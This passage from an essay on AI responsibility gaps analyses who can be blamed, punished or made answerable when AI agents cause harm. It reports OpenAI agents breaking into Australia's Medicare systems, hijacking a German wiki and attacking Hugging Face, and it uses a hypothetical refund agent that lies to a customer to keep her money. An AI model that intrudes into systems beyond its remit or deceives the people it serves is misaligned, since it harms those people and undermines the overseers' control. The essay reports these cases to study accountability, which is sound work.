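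Others blamed OpenAI directly for the break-in. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh called for Australia to prosecute the company and hold its officers accountable. He said OpenAI could easily have prevented the hack, for instance by keeping the agent off the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University found it "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned, because developers program such models to overcome obstacles. If Walsh and McKay are right, OpenAI was at least careless, and the break-in does have a culprit.

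The third complaint was about the delay. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and waited another 30 days before telling the government. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) writes that he first asked how the company had lost control of its software, but increasingly wondered what it owed to the people who had to deal with the result. The agent's creators did not intend what it did, but telling the government was the company's job.

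The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was extremely concerned about the breach. He also said that the company had taken "way too long" to report it and had reported it in an unacceptable way. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) also described officials as furious about the delay. Albanese was still calling the incident itself "completely unacceptable" in November, so the anger seems to have spread to the delay while continuing over the break-in.

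None of these critics asked for the agent to suffer. This is weak evidence about the wider public, because politicians and experts can get something from a company by criticising it but get nothing by criticising software.

The delay is much easier to resent than the break-in, because people at OpenAI had known what happened since August at the latest, and we can ask why they waited without a theory of machine minds. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company finally sent an email at 2.42 in the morning to an address for security tips from the public. In the company's favour, it found the breach through its own review of billions of agent runs, and offered the government a briefing and evidence. But Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, and had confirmed it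 only after Reuters broke the story. A habit of late disclosure would be better evidence of disregard than one late email, which may have an innocent explanation.

Anger about a delay should still be in proportion to the delay. If people had no burglar to punish and so wanted to punish OpenAI's lateness as severely as a burglary, they would be using a real but smaller fault to fill the retribution gap. The company would deserve some of the punishment and be a scapegoat for the rest.

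The government had been slow too. Documents it released to parliament in November show that staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Anger at a foreign company could easily have drawn attention away from these delays.

### Changing the law to find a culprit

Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that a prosecution would be difficult. An AI agent has no legal personality, so in law it can't intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge by the person or company that deployed it, even though the agent had done something they neither directed nor foresaw.

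The government responded in November with plans for a regulator, mandatory safety standards and financial penalties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by government agencies, which included considering a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

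So both people who favour prevention and people who want more criminal law could use the incident to argue their case. The proposed offence would still respect the retributivist's objection to punishing the innocent because, unlike a strict rule of command responsibility, it would not convict a company that had taken reasonable steps. For the same reason, it would give Ana nobody to punish in the variant where the company was careful.

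### Resenting the company itself

OpenAI apologised in September, saying in a statement that it was "sorry and working to do better in the future" and that it should have handled its response better (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). On one view, only people can be sorry, and resentment towards a company is really resentment towards some of its staff.

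The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue otherwise in their 2017 article *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*. Some organisations have beliefs and aims of their own, which guide what they do and can outlast their staff. Björnsson and Hess think such organisations can also have states that work like guilt and indignation, and can therefore be full moral agents.

Ana's company could have something like guilt in this sense. It might investigate her complaint, record that it had wronged her, pay other customers who had never complained, and stop rewarding low payouts even though this cut its profits. These changes could remain after every manager involved had left. If the company does none of this, Ana can resent it for more than particular managers' choices, because its procedures and incentives also show how little her interests count there.

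One objection is that the company feels nothing, so its remorse would be insincere. Björnsson and Hess reply that what matters is the role guilt plays in recognising a wrong and responding to it. If states that work like guilt are enough for a company, they should also be enough for a machine that has them. The refund agent still compares badly with the company, which keeps records, can pay compensation, and employs people who understand Ana's complaint and can act on it.

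Another objection is that penalties on companies leave people unsatisfied, as fines on banks did after 2008. But many people believed that individual bankers had done wrong and were escaping punishment, which would explain their dissatisfaction even if the banks were suitable targets of resentment. A fine also falls largely on shareholders, who may have known nothing about the wrongdoing. *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* summarises legal scholar Thomas Weigend's view that a corporation should be criminally liable for a robot's actions only if people acting for the corporation were at least negligent. On that view, a company can be punished more than any one employee deserves, but not when nobody acting for it was at fault.

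In the variant where the company was careful, Ana therefore has no good reason to resent it for the lie. She would have good reason to resent the delay if the company then took three months to tell her.

### Someone to answer

People who demand a culprit may want someone to explain what happened, pay compensation, apologise or suffer for it. A remedy can provide one of these without the others.

In the 2022 article *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that people can sometimes voluntarily become answerable for harm by an AI system, even if they weren't before. He compares taking responsibility to giving consent. Consent changes what others are permitted to do, and saying "I take responsibility for this" can similarly make the speaker answerable. Kiener rejects an earlier proposal that military commanders accept blame and punishment in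 advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. He defends taking on only answerability, which he thinks people can do after the harm has happened.

In the careful-company variant, the head of refunds could do this for Ana. He could explain how the agent got past the checks, tell her what the company has changed, and apologise on its behalf. She could question him instead of only reading a log. But none of this would make him guilty of the lie, so Ana would still have nobody who deserved to suffer for it.

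In the original story, however, if the head of refunds had chosen to reward low payouts, he would already be answerable, so "taking" responsibility would make an obligation look like generosity. A company might also press a junior employee to volunteer, which would turn Kiener's remedy into another moral crumple zone.

### Someone to pay

After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, an expert quoted by Scimex (2026) warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way of shifting responsibility away from institutions. California has already restricted this excuse. Under its law AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

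The law doesn't make them pay for everything their systems do. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others were at fault. If Ana sued the company in California, it couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had decided to lie on its own. It could still say that she should have checked, and this might work, judging by the mock jurors who moved the machine's share of the fault to the victim. In the careful-company variant, it could also argue that the lie was unforeseeable.

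Ana has an easier claim to her 3,000 euros, because the company owed her that money before the agent said anything. AB 316 would matter more for further losses, for instance if she had missed a rent payment because she didn't have the refund. Neither claim would get her an apology or make anyone suffer.

### Someone to establish what happened

A public inquiry can establish facts that no single victim could discover. Under international rules, for example, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame. Witnesses therefore have less reason to hide their mistakes from them than from a prosecutor. But victims may learn from such an inquiry how a failure happened without learning who deserves blame for it.

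The Australian review did this only in part. The government published its recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The public learned about the government's own delays from emails and text messages released separately at a senator's request.

A single refund would not prompt a national inquiry, but a consumer regulator could compare everything the agent told customers with the claim records. The regulator could then also identify other customers who still believe the company refused their claims. Ana would get an official finding that the agent lied and that her claim was valid. If the regulator found that the company had been careful, she would know that nobody there deserved her resentment, which might relieve her or make her angrier.

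Killoran and Park propose that institutions should also learn from the blame itself. They agree that AI systems can't be responsible, but think it is a mistake to dismiss blame for them as mere scapegoating. They treat it as a "diagnostic signal" and sort it into three kinds:

- Blame from ignorance comes from people who don't understand how the system works. Ana might say, "It just refused me, and I have no idea why." This points to a lack of transparency.
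- Blame for diminished control comes from people who feel that the system has taken a decision away from them. If she says, "Nobody would let me speak to a person," the company should restore human oversight.
- Condemnation comes from people who think that the system crossed a moral line. "It lied to me to keep my money" calls for more than a technical repair, and the company should reconsider what it uses the agent for.

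Sorting complaints like this could help a company find the cause of a problem, but complaints can also mislead investigators. Before Ana saw the log, for example, she might have wrongly blamed a strict refund policy.

Treating Ana's anger as data is also uncomfortable, because it comes close to taking the objective attitude towards her, as someone whose reactions the company should study and manage. Killoran and Park say that blame signals a harm that requires recognition. To give her that recognition, somebody has to reply to her complaint as well as count it.

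### What might satisfy people

Ungless and colleagues call for research into a possible "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. This differs from the retribution gap. A court might punish an executive who fully deserved it, and victims might still be dissatisfied because they wanted something done about the machine. Or nobody might deserve punishment, and the victims might be content with an explanation and compensation.

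Ungless and colleagues want experiments that vary the severity of the harm and compare different kinds of punishment. They note that people may not regard deletion as harmful to an AI system, so deleting it might not satisfy people who want it punished. They also worry that legal responses that completely ignore public expectations may weaken the law's legitimacy. They think researchers should acknowledge the desire to punish AI and consider whether to accommodate it.

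This research would be useful, since nobody knows how many victims want the machine to suffer and how many would accept an admission and a corrected record. But companies could also use it to learn which ritual calms people most cheaply. If Ana's company told her that the agent had suffered terribly before its deletion, knowing that it had no evidence of this, it would be deceiving her a second time, even if she went home satisfied. Experimenters should therefore test whether people remain satisfied once they know what a punishment did to the machine and who chose its goals.

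In the original story, Ana can get most of what she could reasonably want. The company can pay her, correct her record, explain the payout target and apologise, and the managers who chose that target may deserve a penalty. If she also wants the agent itself to be sorry, nobody can promise her that. In the version where the company was careful, she can still get the money, the explanation and the corrected record, but nobody can truthfully confess to having wronged her. Her wish to see a guilty party suffer would go unmet unless a court punished an innocent person.
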